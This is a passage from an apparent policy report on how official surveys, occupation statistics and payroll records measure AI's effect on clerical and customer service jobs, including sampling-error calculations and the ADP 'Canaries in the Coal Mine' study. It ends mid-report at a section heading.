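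The question would still be difficult to answer, because the wholesaler's manager may never have decided to leave a post unfilled because of AI, or even have thought of it as a vacancy. Of two honest managers with identical offices, one could report three unfilled posts and the other none.

Penalties may not make employers more likely to report that AI caused job losses. The automation displacement protection act would require employers to give affected workers 90 days of continued work or pay, or retraining. Those that failed to comply could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. These rules would give workers support that a checkbox doesn't, but they would also make it expensive to name AI as the cause, and officials would find it hard to prove that an employer had left it out. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer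 quoted by Giella, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is specific guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys avoid some of these problems, since firms answer in confidence and have less to gain from a flattering reply. The most frequent is the Census Bureau's fortnightly BTOS. It samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees in rotating panels of 200,000, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Only 10 to 15 per cent reply, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation. That leaves 20,000 to 30,000 replies per round.

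With that many answers, chance alone would move a national figure of 25 per cent by only about half a percentage point. The larger risk is that firms that reply differ from those that don't. Suppose 25 per cent of the firms that reply use AI but only 10 per cent of the rest do. With a response rate of 12.5 per cent, the true figure would be about 12 per cent. Sending out more questionnaires would not correct the error. The Census Bureau can adjust for firms' size and industry, but not for an owner's interest in technology.

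Detailed results are less reliable. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau withholds about 28 per cent of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality. A count of one state's payroll bureaus that use AI is unlikely to be available or accurate.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal for back-office work. From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In a separate article, Goldschlag compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. The second business could reasonably have answered no to the old question, as could the wholesaler, which sells goods and uses AI only to process invoices.

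In November 2025 the Census Bureau began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting use jumped from 10 to 17 per cent. If nothing else changed, the old wording missed about four in ten AI-using firms. Many of those firms probably used AI for the kind of support work that clerks do. TechInformed notes that the Census Bureau started a new series because the two sets of answers are not comparable. Joining them would show a false surge in AI use.

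Use has risen steadily since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts it at 24.6 per cent of firms in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. Larger firms use AI more: in the October release, Willison's averages over six rounds were 40.7 per cent for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8 per cent for those with 20 to 49.

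A firm that says "yes" when asked whether it uses AI may have anything from one manager drafting letters to a fully automated call centre. On 17 November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking extra questions about AI use in 15 business functions, including finance, human resources and customer service (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney and colleagues found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the first months of the new questions, and that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions.

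### Assisting workers or replacing tasks

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026) compares the answers in *AI and Employment*.

| Reported effect on employment | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

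The shares presumably refer to firms that use AI, since 5.4 per cent reported a change in the first period, about the same as the share of all firms that used AI. Answers were similar for small and large firms. At least 92 per cent reported no change in every sector except information, which includes software and publishing. Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, titles the post "So Far, So Good".

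This is good evidence that few employers had knowingly cut staff because of AI by early 2026, but weaker evidence about the number of jobs. Each firm gives one answer, so an insurer that cuts 500 posts counts the same as a shop that hires one assistant. Equal shares of firms growing and shrinking therefore don't imply equal numbers of jobs gained and lost. The six-month window also makes a gradual change look small. If a different 2 per cent of firms cut jobs in each half-year, 12 per cent would have done so after three years.

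The question is also hard to answer when a firm loses clerks by attrition. The wholesaler lost at most one employee in any six-month period, and each left for an ordinary reason. Its manager would probably have answered "no change" every time. The question about total employment would also leave out the worker in Manila, whom the contractor employed.

Firms were more willing to report changes in tasks. In Goldschlag's summary of Bonney and colleagues' results, 44 per cent of firms using AI used it to assist workers, 10 per cent used it to replace workers' tasks, and 11 per cent had created new tasks. The 44 per cent figure is higher in a later version of the paper. Of the firms replacing tasks, 71 per cent said that only a small number were affected. At the adoption rate of the time, this means about 2 per cent of all firms used AI to replace tasks, and about 0.5 per cent replaced more than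 a small number.

These categories don't show whether jobs were lost. The software company that gave its support agents an AI assistant would truthfully report that AI was helping its workers, even though it could then have handled the same volume with fewer of them. Another firm might use AI to replace data entry entirely but give the keyer other work.

### A slower survey and a view from executives

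The Census Bureau also runs the Annual Business Survey, which reaches between 300,000 and 850,000 firms depending on the year. Its longer form allows detailed questions, including how adopting AI affected the number of workers, and the Bureau tests them carefully. But the survey has asked about AI only in some years, and the results are published late. The 2023 survey covered 2020 to 2022, and its results came out in autumn 2024. About 6 per cent of firms reported using AI, but because of the period covered, the survey provides almost no information about generative AI.

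Goldschlag also cites a study, based on several years of this survey, which found that manufacturers' productivity fell after they adopted AI and then grew. If office work follows the same pattern, a firm in its first year of using AI may truthfully report no saving, or even extra work, and then need fewer clerks two years later. In that case, early survey answers would understate the eventual effect.

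The Census Bureau's 2025 Annual Integrated Economic Survey should be another new source, because the bureau planned to ask firms how much they spend on AI. As of mid-2026, the survey's latest available results were for 2023.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives were asked how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years and what effects they expected over the next three. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity so far, which agrees with the Census results, although those covered only six months.

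The two surveys agree much less on how many firms use AI. In the executive survey, 69 per cent of firms did, about four times the Census figure for a similar period. Several differences could contribute, such as the mix of firms, the definition of AI and who answers. A Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of American surveys also found gaps. According to TechInformed, its explanations include the wording of questions, how much use is needed to count, how much the person answering knows, and possibly a wish to give the answer that sounds best. For example, the owner of a small firm may not know that its accounting software contains AI, and a chief executive may be reluctant to say that the firm uses none.

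The executives expected larger effects than they had experienced. On average, they predicted that over three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. These numbers fit the task model. If each worker produces 1.4 per cent more and the firm sells only 0.8 per cent more, it needs about 0.6 per cent fewer workers. Employees, however, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

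A cut of 0.7 per cent would mean about 1.1 million jobs if it applied to all US payroll employment. If all of those jobs were in office and administrative support, that group would lose about 6 per cent of its workers in three years. Nothing in the survey suggests that the losses would fall entirely on clerks, and the executives are guessing about a technology that they themselves used for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If clerks bore half the cut, they would still lose about 180,000 jobs a year, well above the 75,000 a year that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects.

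### Why the answers get worse with time

Goldschlag warns that employers' accounts of AI's effects become less reliable the longer they use it. Soon after a firm installs a new tool, its managers remember how many people the work used to take and have changed little else. Later they may reorganise the office, buy other software or merge departments, partly because of AI. If employment then falls, it is unclear whether AI or the later changes caused the drop.

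After six months, the wholesaler's manager could reasonably estimate that eight clerks would have needed help at month-end without the software. Five years on, the firm may have a new ordering system, twice as many suppliers and a different manager who has only known the office with seven clerks. To say how AI affected employment, the new manager would have to guess how many clerks the firm would have needed without it.

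The number of posts lost to computers at Cabot Bank was similarly uncertain, because it depended on whether the reorganisation counted. Researchers could ask follow-up questions to establish this, but a firm filling in a short questionnaire has to choose between "decreased" and "no change".

Respondents may also change what they count as AI. Early rounds of the Annual Business Survey asked about technologies such as machine learning and machine vision, while many owners now probably think first of chatbots. Software that reads invoices may seem like AI in its first year and like ordinary accounting software by its fifth, so a firm could report that it had stopped using AI while still using the same software.

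Offshoring was easier for employers to report than AI use is. Sending payroll to a supplier in India required a decision, a contract and a starting date, so a manager could still say years later whether it had happened. A firm can get AI through an update to software it already uses, without making any decision about jobs.

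## What official occupation statistics can and cannot detect

If the number of bookkeeping clerks fell faster after generative AI arrived than before, and faster than the number of similar workers whose jobs AI barely affects, that would be evidence of displacement even if no employer cited AI as the reason. Two official US surveys count workers by occupation. The Current Population Survey (CPS) interviews households and was designed to produce a reliable national unemployment rate. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey collects data from employers and was designed to give a detailed picture of jobs and wages. Neither is good at detecting gradual change in a single occupation.

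### How the household survey counts a clerk

Census Bureau interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households each month and ask about every member aged 16 or over, though one person may answer for the rest. The questions cover the week that includes the 12th. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household Data* (2006), anyone who did at least an hour of paid work that week counts as employed, and a person with two jobs counts once, in the job with the longer hours. A household stays in the sample for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four, so three quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next, and half is the same a year later.

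Interviewers record each person's job title and main duties, and coders use that description to assign an occupation. Someone who answers for a parent may know only that the parent works in an office, which gives the coder little information.

The survey records whether unemployed people lost a job, left one, finished a temporary one, or are entering or re-entering the labour market, but not why an employer no longer needed a clerk. These categories also miss clerks who retire or find other work, because they are not counted as unemployed. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that the survey also has a supplement on displaced workers every other January. It asks why they lost a job, and they can answer that the employer abolished their position, but few will know whether software was the reason.

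Two other features complicate comparisons over time. Fewer households respond than a decade ago, as Beech points out, so the sample is smaller and may be less representative. Each January the Bureau adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months. In January 2025 this raised the estimate of total employment by about two million people, or more than 1 per cent. The same percentage increase among office workers would add nearly 200,000 people to the count, even if employers had hired no one.

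### How the employer survey counts the same clerk

For the OEWS, employers report how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. The Bureau surveys about 1.1 million workplaces over three years in six half-yearly rounds, which is enough to give counts by occupation within a single industry or city. The CPS cannot do this. But OEWS employers don't report who left, who arrived or why. Unlike the CPS, the OEWS also doesn't record hours, so a clerk whose week shrinks from 40 hours to 25 still counts as one job.

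Pooling six survey rounds makes the estimates more stable but slower to reflect change. Suppose every employer cut its clerical staff by 12 per cent right after a survey round. A year later, two of the six rounds would reflect the cut, so the published count would be down about 4 per cent. The full 12 per cent would appear only after three years. If each round counts equally, the May 2025 estimates describe office staffing in about February 2024, on average, although the Bureau scales them to current employment in each industry. Partly for this reason, the Bureau advises caution in using the survey for year-to-year comparisons.

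### When the labels change

Both surveys use the government's standard list of occupations, which officials revise every eight to ten years. The 2018 revision moved about two million stock clerks from the office and administrative support group to transport. The office group had 22.0 million jobs around 2016, according to national counts republished by the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions, and 17.75 million in May 2025. The reclassification accounts for nearly half of this apparent loss of 4.3 million jobs.

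Occupation labels also shift without a formal revision. Employers reported 556,820 medical secretaries around 2016 and 961,610 in May 2025, a rise of 73 per cent. Health care grew much less over those years, so employers probably now use this label for many people they used to call secretaries or receptionists. Some of the decline in ordinary secretaries is therefore likely to be relabelling.

Catch-all categories cause a similar problem. "General office clerks" covers people whose duties are too varied for a specific clerical occupation, and with 2.46 million jobs it is the second-largest occupation in the group. If software takes over most of a billing clerk's invoices and the clerk starts answering the phone and ordering supplies, the next survey may classify them as a general office clerk. The number of billing clerks then falls, although the job still exists. If the firm instead lets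 the billing clerk go and gives the billing to a general clerk, the number of general clerks doesn't change, although the general clerk's work has.

### The smallest fall the household survey can detect

The Bureau publishes a formula for the sampling error in CPS estimates, which is the error that arises because a different set of households would have given a slightly different answer. In the 2006 version, the standard error of a monthly estimate *x* is

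√(*ax*² + *bx*)

where *a* = −0.0000167 and *b* = 3,067.77 for total employment. The published list has no separate values for employment by occupation, so the calculation below uses these. For an occupation of 1.5 million people, slightly more than the number of bookkeeping clerks, the standard error is about 67,600.

The standard error of a change between two dates is the standard error of a single estimate multiplied by a factor that reflects how much of the sample the two dates share. The factor is 0.82 for consecutive months, 1.19 for the same month a year apart, and 0.79 for the averages of two consecutive years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally tests at the 90 per cent confidence level, so a change must exceed 1.645 times its standard error to be significant. With a standard error of 67,600 for a single month, the smallest significant fall from one month to the next is 1.645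 × 0.82 × 67,600, or about 91,000 people.

| Group | From one month to the next | Same month a year later | Between two yearly averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All office and administrative support (16.2 million) | 287,000 (1.8%) | 417,000 (2.6%) | 277,000 (1.7%) |
| One occupation (1.5 million) | 91,000 (6.1%) | 132,000 (8.8%) | 88,000 (5.9%) |
| One age group in that occupation (150,000) | 29,000 (19%) | 42,000 (28%) | 28,000 (19%) |

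An occupation of 1.5 million probably has 600 or 700 people in the CPS sample, and an age group a tenth of that size probably has 60 or 70. The age group's standard error is about a third as large as the occupation's, so its employment has to fall by roughly three times as much in percentage terms for the survey to detect it. Goldschlag calls the CPS "inappropriate" for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25, and the same applies to young payroll clerks.

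These thresholds are somewhat optimistic. If the true fall equals the threshold, the survey will show a significant change only about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the fall must be about one and a half times as large, or 13 per cent over a year for the occupation of 1.5 million. Standard errors are also larger now than in 2006. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) applies a newer formula to some of the same examples, and the resulting standard errors are 6 or 7 per cent higher. Neither formula allows for mistakes in coding occupations.

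The Bureau projects that office and administrative support will lose about 4 per cent of its jobs in a decade. Even if AI made the typical clerical occupation shrink five times as fast, by 2 per cent a year, one year's fall would be far below the 6 to 9 per cent change that the survey can detect in an occupation of 1.5 million people. The recorded fall in the entire group, from 16.5 million people in the third quarter of 2025 to 16.2 million a year later, is also close to the limit of what the survey can detect. Averaging over three months reduces the error, but perhaps not by enough to rule out chance.

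### The latest counts

The OEWS has a far larger sample, so sampling error is less of a problem for large occupations. The table compares its May 2025 counts with its May 2024 counts, which come from two websites that republish the Bureau's figures: Singulariki's *Office and Administrative Support Occupations* and Salary by Occupation's page of the same name.

The last column gives a pace to compare them with. For general clerks and bookkeeping clerks, it is the average yearly change since about 2016, and for data entry keyers, since 2007. These are mostly trends from before generative AI because, with the pooling, the May 2024 counts describe staffing around February 2023, on average. For customer service and secretaries, the column shows the Bureau's projection for 2024 to 2034, which assumes that technology advances at its historical pace. Past trends are not used for these two because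 customer service was still growing in the 2010s and relabelling distorts the secretaries' figures.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change | Pace for comparison, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | −4.8% | −0.6% (projected) |
| General office clerks | 2,510,550 | 2,464,940 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,737,820 | 1,706,790 | −1.8% | −0.2% (projected) |
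| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,455,770 | 1,373,680 | −5.6% | −0.9% |
| Data entry keyers | 135,280 | 127,080 | −6.1% | −4.3% |

Together the five occupations lost about 297,000 jobs, roughly four times the 75,000 a year that the Bureau projects for the whole group. Bookkeeping and customer service account for most of the loss. Both have clearly departed from their earlier pace, but general clerks have not.

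These figures are the most suggestive official evidence that something has changed in the back office, but they don't show when it changed. The two estimates share four survey rounds. For the later estimate, the Bureau replaced employers' answers from November 2021 and May 2022 with those from November 2024 and May 2025. The one-year change in the pooled figure is therefore closer to the average yearly change over three years, starting a year before ChatGPT appeared. That period also includes the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates.

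The pattern across occupations does not fit exposure scores well either. In Singulariki's table, which uses a version of the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, bookkeeping clerks score 31 per cent, customer service representatives 70 per cent and general clerks 50 per cent. Bookkeeping scores lowest of the three but lost jobs fastest. Accounting software that connects to banks and suppliers may have mattered more there than language models, or the 2023 ratings may have underrated what AI can do with accounts.

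GAO had much the same problem with offshoring in 2004. Official employment counts had fallen in some of the occupations that people thought easiest to move abroad, but the 2001 recession and the collapse of the technology boom happened at the same time. GAO could not attribute the declines to offshoring or rule it out as a cause.

### Testing for a break in an existing decline

Clerical employment was falling long before 2022, so the useful question is whether it has fallen faster since. The standard test fits a line to the logarithm of employment and allows its slope to change at a chosen date:

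ln(jobs) = *a* + *g* × (years) + *d* × (years since the chosen date) + error

Here *g* is approximately the yearly growth rate before the date, and *d* is the change in that rate afterwards. If an occupation shrank by 2 per cent a year before November 2022 and by 4 per cent a year after, *g* is about −0.02 and *d* is also about −0.02. An economist then tests whether *d* is too far from zero to be due to chance.

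An occupation of 1.5 million that followed this path would be about 58,000 people below its old trend after two years and about 85,000 below it after three. Because of sampling error in the CPS yearly averages, a gap has to reach roughly 70,000 to be statistically significant, so the test would probably need a third year of data even if the old trend were known exactly.

The trend before AI is never known exactly, and the choice of starting year can reverse the result. The number of bookkeeping clerks fell from 1,859,000 in 2007 to 1,566,960 in about 2016. At that pace there would have been 1.32 million in May 2025. The actual count was 4 per cent higher, so the decline seems to have slowed. Between about 2014 and 2016, however, the number fell by only half a per cent, according to the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions. Continuing that pace gives 1.53 million, and the actual count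 was 10 per cent lower, so the decline seems to have sped up. The longer period includes the 2008 financial crisis and the shorter one a strong recovery, and neither is obviously the right guide to what would have happened without AI.

A careful test takes some precautions:

- The economist fixes the date in advance. Anyone who looks through the data for the sharpest bend and then tests it will often find a "significant" break where there is none.
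- The calculation of error allows for overlap. Successive OEWS estimates share four of their six rounds, so ten yearly estimates contain much less information than ten independent ones.
- The economist repeats the test with false dates, such as 2015 or 2018. If these also produce breaks, the one in 2022 means little.
- A comparison group of occupations that AI barely affects shows whether the whole economy slowed at the same time.

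The comparison group makes the test a difference-in-differences analysis. This removes the effects of anything that hit both groups equally, but not of something that hit office work alone, such as high interest rates that reduced mortgage processing. Remote work could also distort the comparison, because jobs that people can do from home often have high AI scores. Goldschlag cites Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found that working from home predicted falls in early-career hiring more reliably than AI did.

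### The mix of occupations

Another approach is to measure whether the occupational mix of the entire labour market is changing unusually fast. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues did this for the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, using CPS data to calculate a dissimilarity index. The index is the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix. It equals half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, with rises and falls both counted as positive. If clerks go from 12 to 11 per cent of workers, nurses go from 8 to 9 per cent, and nothing else changes, the index is 1.

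Gimbel and colleagues compared changes in the occupational mix since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with changes after earlier technologies spread, including the internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports their finding that the labour market was broadly stable over the first 33 months, up to August 2025. The occupational mix had changed slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, by about one percentage point, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. Goldschlag's 2026 review also reports no significant change so far.

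This is good evidence against a general upheaval, but the index is not very sensitive to job losses among office and administrative workers, who make up about a tenth of employed people. If AI had eliminated 5 per cent of their jobs, or about 800,000, the index would have risen by only about half a point. The Bureau expects the group to take more than ten years to lose that many jobs. The index would also not change if losses were spread evenly over all occupations, because each occupation's share of employment would stay the same.

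### Studies of the same survey that disagree

Two 2025 studies that attached AI exposure scores to CPS records reached conflicting conclusions, according to Goldschlag's summary. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found little sign that employment had changed differently for exposed workers, while Dominski and Lee found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours among workers in more exposed occupations.

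The scores probably explain part of the difference. Dominski and Lee had AI models rate tasks and let the ratings rise as the technology improved, whereas most studies use fixed scores. Yin and Ogut showed that changing only the source of the scores can nearly double the estimated effect on employment. Dominski and Lee also compared the winter beginning in October 2022 with the same months two years later. With only two periods, they could not distinguish a new decline from one already under way.

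Other evidence from the CPS suggests that something besides AI is affecting young workers. Ozimek and Goldschlag (2026) found that the labour market had weakened for those without degrees as well as for graduates, although graduates are more likely to have exposed jobs. On balance, a small effect on exposed workers is compatible with all of these studies, but a large one is not. The sample includes too few clerks for any of these studies to show much about them.

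### Three million missing jobs

In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the labour economist Gad Levanon estimates a counterfactual for employment in finance, insurance, information, professional services and business services combined. He uses the Bureau's monthly payroll survey, which counts jobs by industry and not by occupation. Employment in these industries grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019. Levanon extends the trend from those years from December 2019 to February 2026 and finds that actual employment is about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below it. Professional and business services account for about 2 million of the gap, financial activities for 735,000 and information for 246,000.

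Levanon thinks managers did this mostly by not opening posts or not filling vacancies, which is how the wholesaler lost its clerks. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Levanon's figures imply about 33.4 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 34.5 million in early 2026, and readers can use these to calculate the gap at other growth rates.

| Assumed yearly growth without AI | Jobs expected in early 2026 | Missing jobs |
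|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% | 36.6 million | 2.1 million |
| 1.0% | 35.5 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.5% | 34.4 million | none |

The 1.9 per cent came from the later years of a long recovery, when unemployment was falling and employers could hire people who had been out of work. That could not have continued indefinitely, with or without AI.

Levanon argues that if the causes were temporary, the gap would close as conditions settled, whereas it is widening. But the gap would also widen every year if the assumed growth rate were too high. If employment would have grown by 1 per cent a year without AI, a projection that assumes 1.9 per cent would overstate it by more each year.

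Applying the same method to the whole economy also produces a shortfall. Total US payroll employment grew by about 1.6 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019. If that trend had continued to early 2026, there would be about 167 million jobs. The actual total is between 158 and 159 million, about 5 per cent lower. Since most of those jobs are outside Levanon's industries, much of the 8 per cent gap in those industries probably reflects something general, such as an ageing workforce. Their shortfall beyond the economy-wide 5 per cent is a little over a million jobs.

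According to Levanon, employment in these industries had returned to its old trend by late 2022 and then fell below it, while output kept growing. AI could explain that remainder, but so could firms hiring too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then stopping. Levanon replies that technology companies, which are usually blamed for overhiring, make up less than a tenth of the gap. But the industries outside technology may have overhired too, since they were back on trend when the economy as a whole was not.

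The estimate also covers whole industries rather than clerks specifically. It includes the security guards, cleaners and temporary warehouse staff who work in business services, and leaves out the many clerks in hospitals, schools, shops and government offices. Levanon acknowledges that the gap does not prove AI is the only cause. The gap is best read as an upper limit on AI's possible effect in these industries, and probably a generous one.

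### Duties that change while the title stays the same

Even a perfect count of every occupation would miss much of what AI does in an office. The wholesaler's accounts-payable clerks are classified as bookkeeping clerks whether they key in invoices or handle only the unusual cases. If sales had grown enough for the wholesaler to keep all ten, the counts would not have changed.

Cabot Bank's exceptions clerks likewise remained clerks when their jobs became broader and better paid. Wage data might show part of such a change. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained at a July 2026 hearing that existing statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). Most experts at the hearing expected AI to change tasks more than it eliminated jobs. If they are right, the official counts will miss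 most of AI's effects.

The Department of Labor's O*NET catalogue lists tasks, but it describes each occupation as a whole and updates only some occupations each year. It shows what a typical payroll clerk does, but not how the hours payroll clerks spend on data entry have changed since last year.

### New questions and linked records

Many proposals for better data start with the quarterly wage records that employers already file for unemployment insurance. These cover nearly all employees, so they have almost no sampling error, and the Census Bureau uses them to follow individual workers between employers. Their main weakness for this purpose is that they record a worker's industry but not occupation. Beech puts the delay before release at four to six months, and Goldschlag puts it at about nine months for the published tables.

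Goldschlag suggests two ways to add occupations. One is to take them from income tax returns, where people state their occupation, and Bryant and colleagues (2024) have made progress on this. The other is for states to require employers to report an occupation code with each wage record. Washington State has begun to do so, and Beech reports that more states now collect job titles or hours. The main difficulty would be getting 50 states to use the same codes.

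A further step is to link these records to the surveys in which firms report their AI use. Researchers could then compare what happened to clerks at thousands of firms that adopted AI and at similar firms that did not. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, recommended both measures at the Senate hearing. The comparison would still be biased because growing firms adopt AI sooner, and it would leave out contractors, who have no wage records.

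Other proposals would add questions to existing surveys:

| Survey | Proposed addition | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, a monthly survey of employers | Whether the firm uses AI, and how many hires and departures AI caused | Occupations; effects that managers don't recognise |
| CPS | Whether workers use AI, for which tasks and how much | Why employers cut or left posts unfilled |
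| Annual Business Survey and BTOS | Detailed AI questions every year | How many jobs went in each occupation |

The job-openings survey would count jobs, whereas firms now report only an increase, a decrease or no change. In a March 2026 letter to the statistical agencies, a bipartisan group of senators asked for such counts and for the survey to cover occupations. Goldschlag opposes adding occupations, arguing that wage records would provide more detail without burdening employers. The survey covers only about 16,000 workplaces, according to Beech, so its figures for payroll clerks would be very rough.

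Banks and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, want to put some of these ideas into law. Their AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks introduced in December 2025, would add AI questions to federal surveys, have the Department of Labor track how workers move between affected jobs, and encourage companies to share data on their AI use. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. The bill had not become law by the July hearing.

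### The government's AI workforce hub

The Trump administration has gone furthest toward using companies' own data. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposed that the Hub link records of AI use to data on employment, pay and hiring. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer promised a public portal within "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

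Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported that in August the acting labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data. HR Brew's *DOL to tap Big Tech and others for AI workplace data* quoted his reason: "The government doesn't have the data." The same month the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) for occupations, which have the same limits as other exposure scores.

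The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised data or insights. Some could help measure back-office work. UKG, Workday and Deel sell payroll and personnel software, ManpowerGroup and Randstad supply agency staff, and LinkedIn, Indeed and Lightcast have data on careers and job advertisements. The page describes what the Hub will study but gives no findings.

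Company data would be quicker and more detailed than official surveys, but one software firm's customers are not a random sample of employers, and a company can stop sharing data when doing so no longer suits its business. Several partners also sell AI, which gives them an interest in what the Hub concludes. The partners do not include the payroll processor ADP or Anthropic, whose records already support much of the published research.

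## What payroll records show about clerical and customer service jobs

ADP, the payroll processor missing from the Hub's list of partners, handles pay for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Records on that scale can show changes among young clerks, while the CPS may reach only 60 or 70 of them in any one occupation. Employers also keep payroll records carefully because staff and tax authorities notice mistakes, and ADP's figures reach researchers within weeks. The records follow the same workers and employers from month to month, so an economist can tell whether an occupation shrank because more people left or because fewer joined, whereas the OEWS gives only total employment.

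### Records without an occupation

Most states don't collect occupations in their unemployment insurance wage records, so the wholesaler's entries would show that it had stopped paying two people, but not whether they were clerks or drivers. Sorting workers by industry doesn't help much, since clerks work in every industry. If clerks hold 11 per cent of an industry's jobs and employers cut a tenth of those clerical jobs, the industry's total falls by about 1 per cent, a drop that a slow quarter could just as easily cause.

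In a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, Tucker used figures built from these records to compare industries within states. Early-career hiring fell in the more exposed industries right after the release of ChatGPT, although some of the decline may have begun earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Because the comparison is by industry, it can't separate an insurer's claims clerks from its programmers.

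### How German records revealed outsourcing

German social security records include workers' occupations. *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2017) used these records to find canteen, cleaning, security and logistics jobs that employers had handed to contractors. One cleaner moving from a hospital to a cleaning company looks like an ordinary job change. But if 40 of the hospital's cleaners work for the same cleaning company a year later, and the hospital is still open, it has almost certainly outsourced its cleaning.

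Goldschmidt and Schmieder then compared these workers' pay before and after outsourcing with pay in similar jobs that stayed in-house. In an early version of the paper, they reported that wages in the outsourced jobs fell by 10 to 15 per cent relative to the in-house jobs. They concluded that the workers had lost a premium their old employers had paid, and that outsourcing accounted for roughly a tenth of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

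The method relies on many workers making the same move at the same time. Workers displaced by AI don't move together like this, and the wholesaler's three clerks all went different ways. The method would also miss most office work sent to India or to a payroll bureau, because the supplier uses its own staff. Parts of it could still be useful for measuring AI displacement.

| Step in the German method | Could it work for AI? |
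|---|---|
| Find the date of the change from workers' moves | No. The date would have to come from a survey or from records of software purchases |
| Compare affected jobs with similar jobs elsewhere | Yes, if the records include occupations |
| Follow the workers afterwards | Yes for people who leave, no for people the firm never hired |
| Detect a transfer to a contractor | Yes, which would help to rule out outsourcing as the cause |

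An economist could also look for departments that lose people at the usual rate but stop hiring while the rest of the firm keeps hiring. A single office is too small to show this reliably. If a ten-clerk office normally hires three people in two years, chance alone would leave about 5 per cent of such offices with no hires in that time. The pattern would be meaningful only across thousands of firms, and in most American states an economist could not identify the departments from the records.

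### The ADP study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's job titles to make up for the missing occupations. The Stanford researchers first published the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used ADP throughout that period. They ranked occupations by the 2023 ratings of what language models could do and divided them into five groups.

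Payroll records show no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at the firms covered grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025.

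The total number of workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms fell by only 1.9 per cent, so the 19 per cent figure does not mean that a fifth of young people's jobs disappeared. Exposed occupations employed 57 of every 100 young workers at the start. If five of those 57 had taken less exposed jobs instead, exposed employment would have fallen by 9 per cent and less exposed employment would have risen by 12 per cent. The shortfall would then be 18 per cent with nobody out of work, because each person who switched would lower exposed employment and raise less exposed employment.

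The size of the decline also depends on how the researchers treat missing job titles, which affect about 30 per cent of the sample. They fill each gap with the same worker's occupation in an earlier month or, failing that, a later one. With this method, employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 per cent. It fell by 8 per cent when they dropped workers with gaps, and by 7 per cent when they filled gaps only from earlier months. The least exposed groups grew in all three versions, so the divergence appears in these records whichever method is used.

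### Comparing jobs within the same firm

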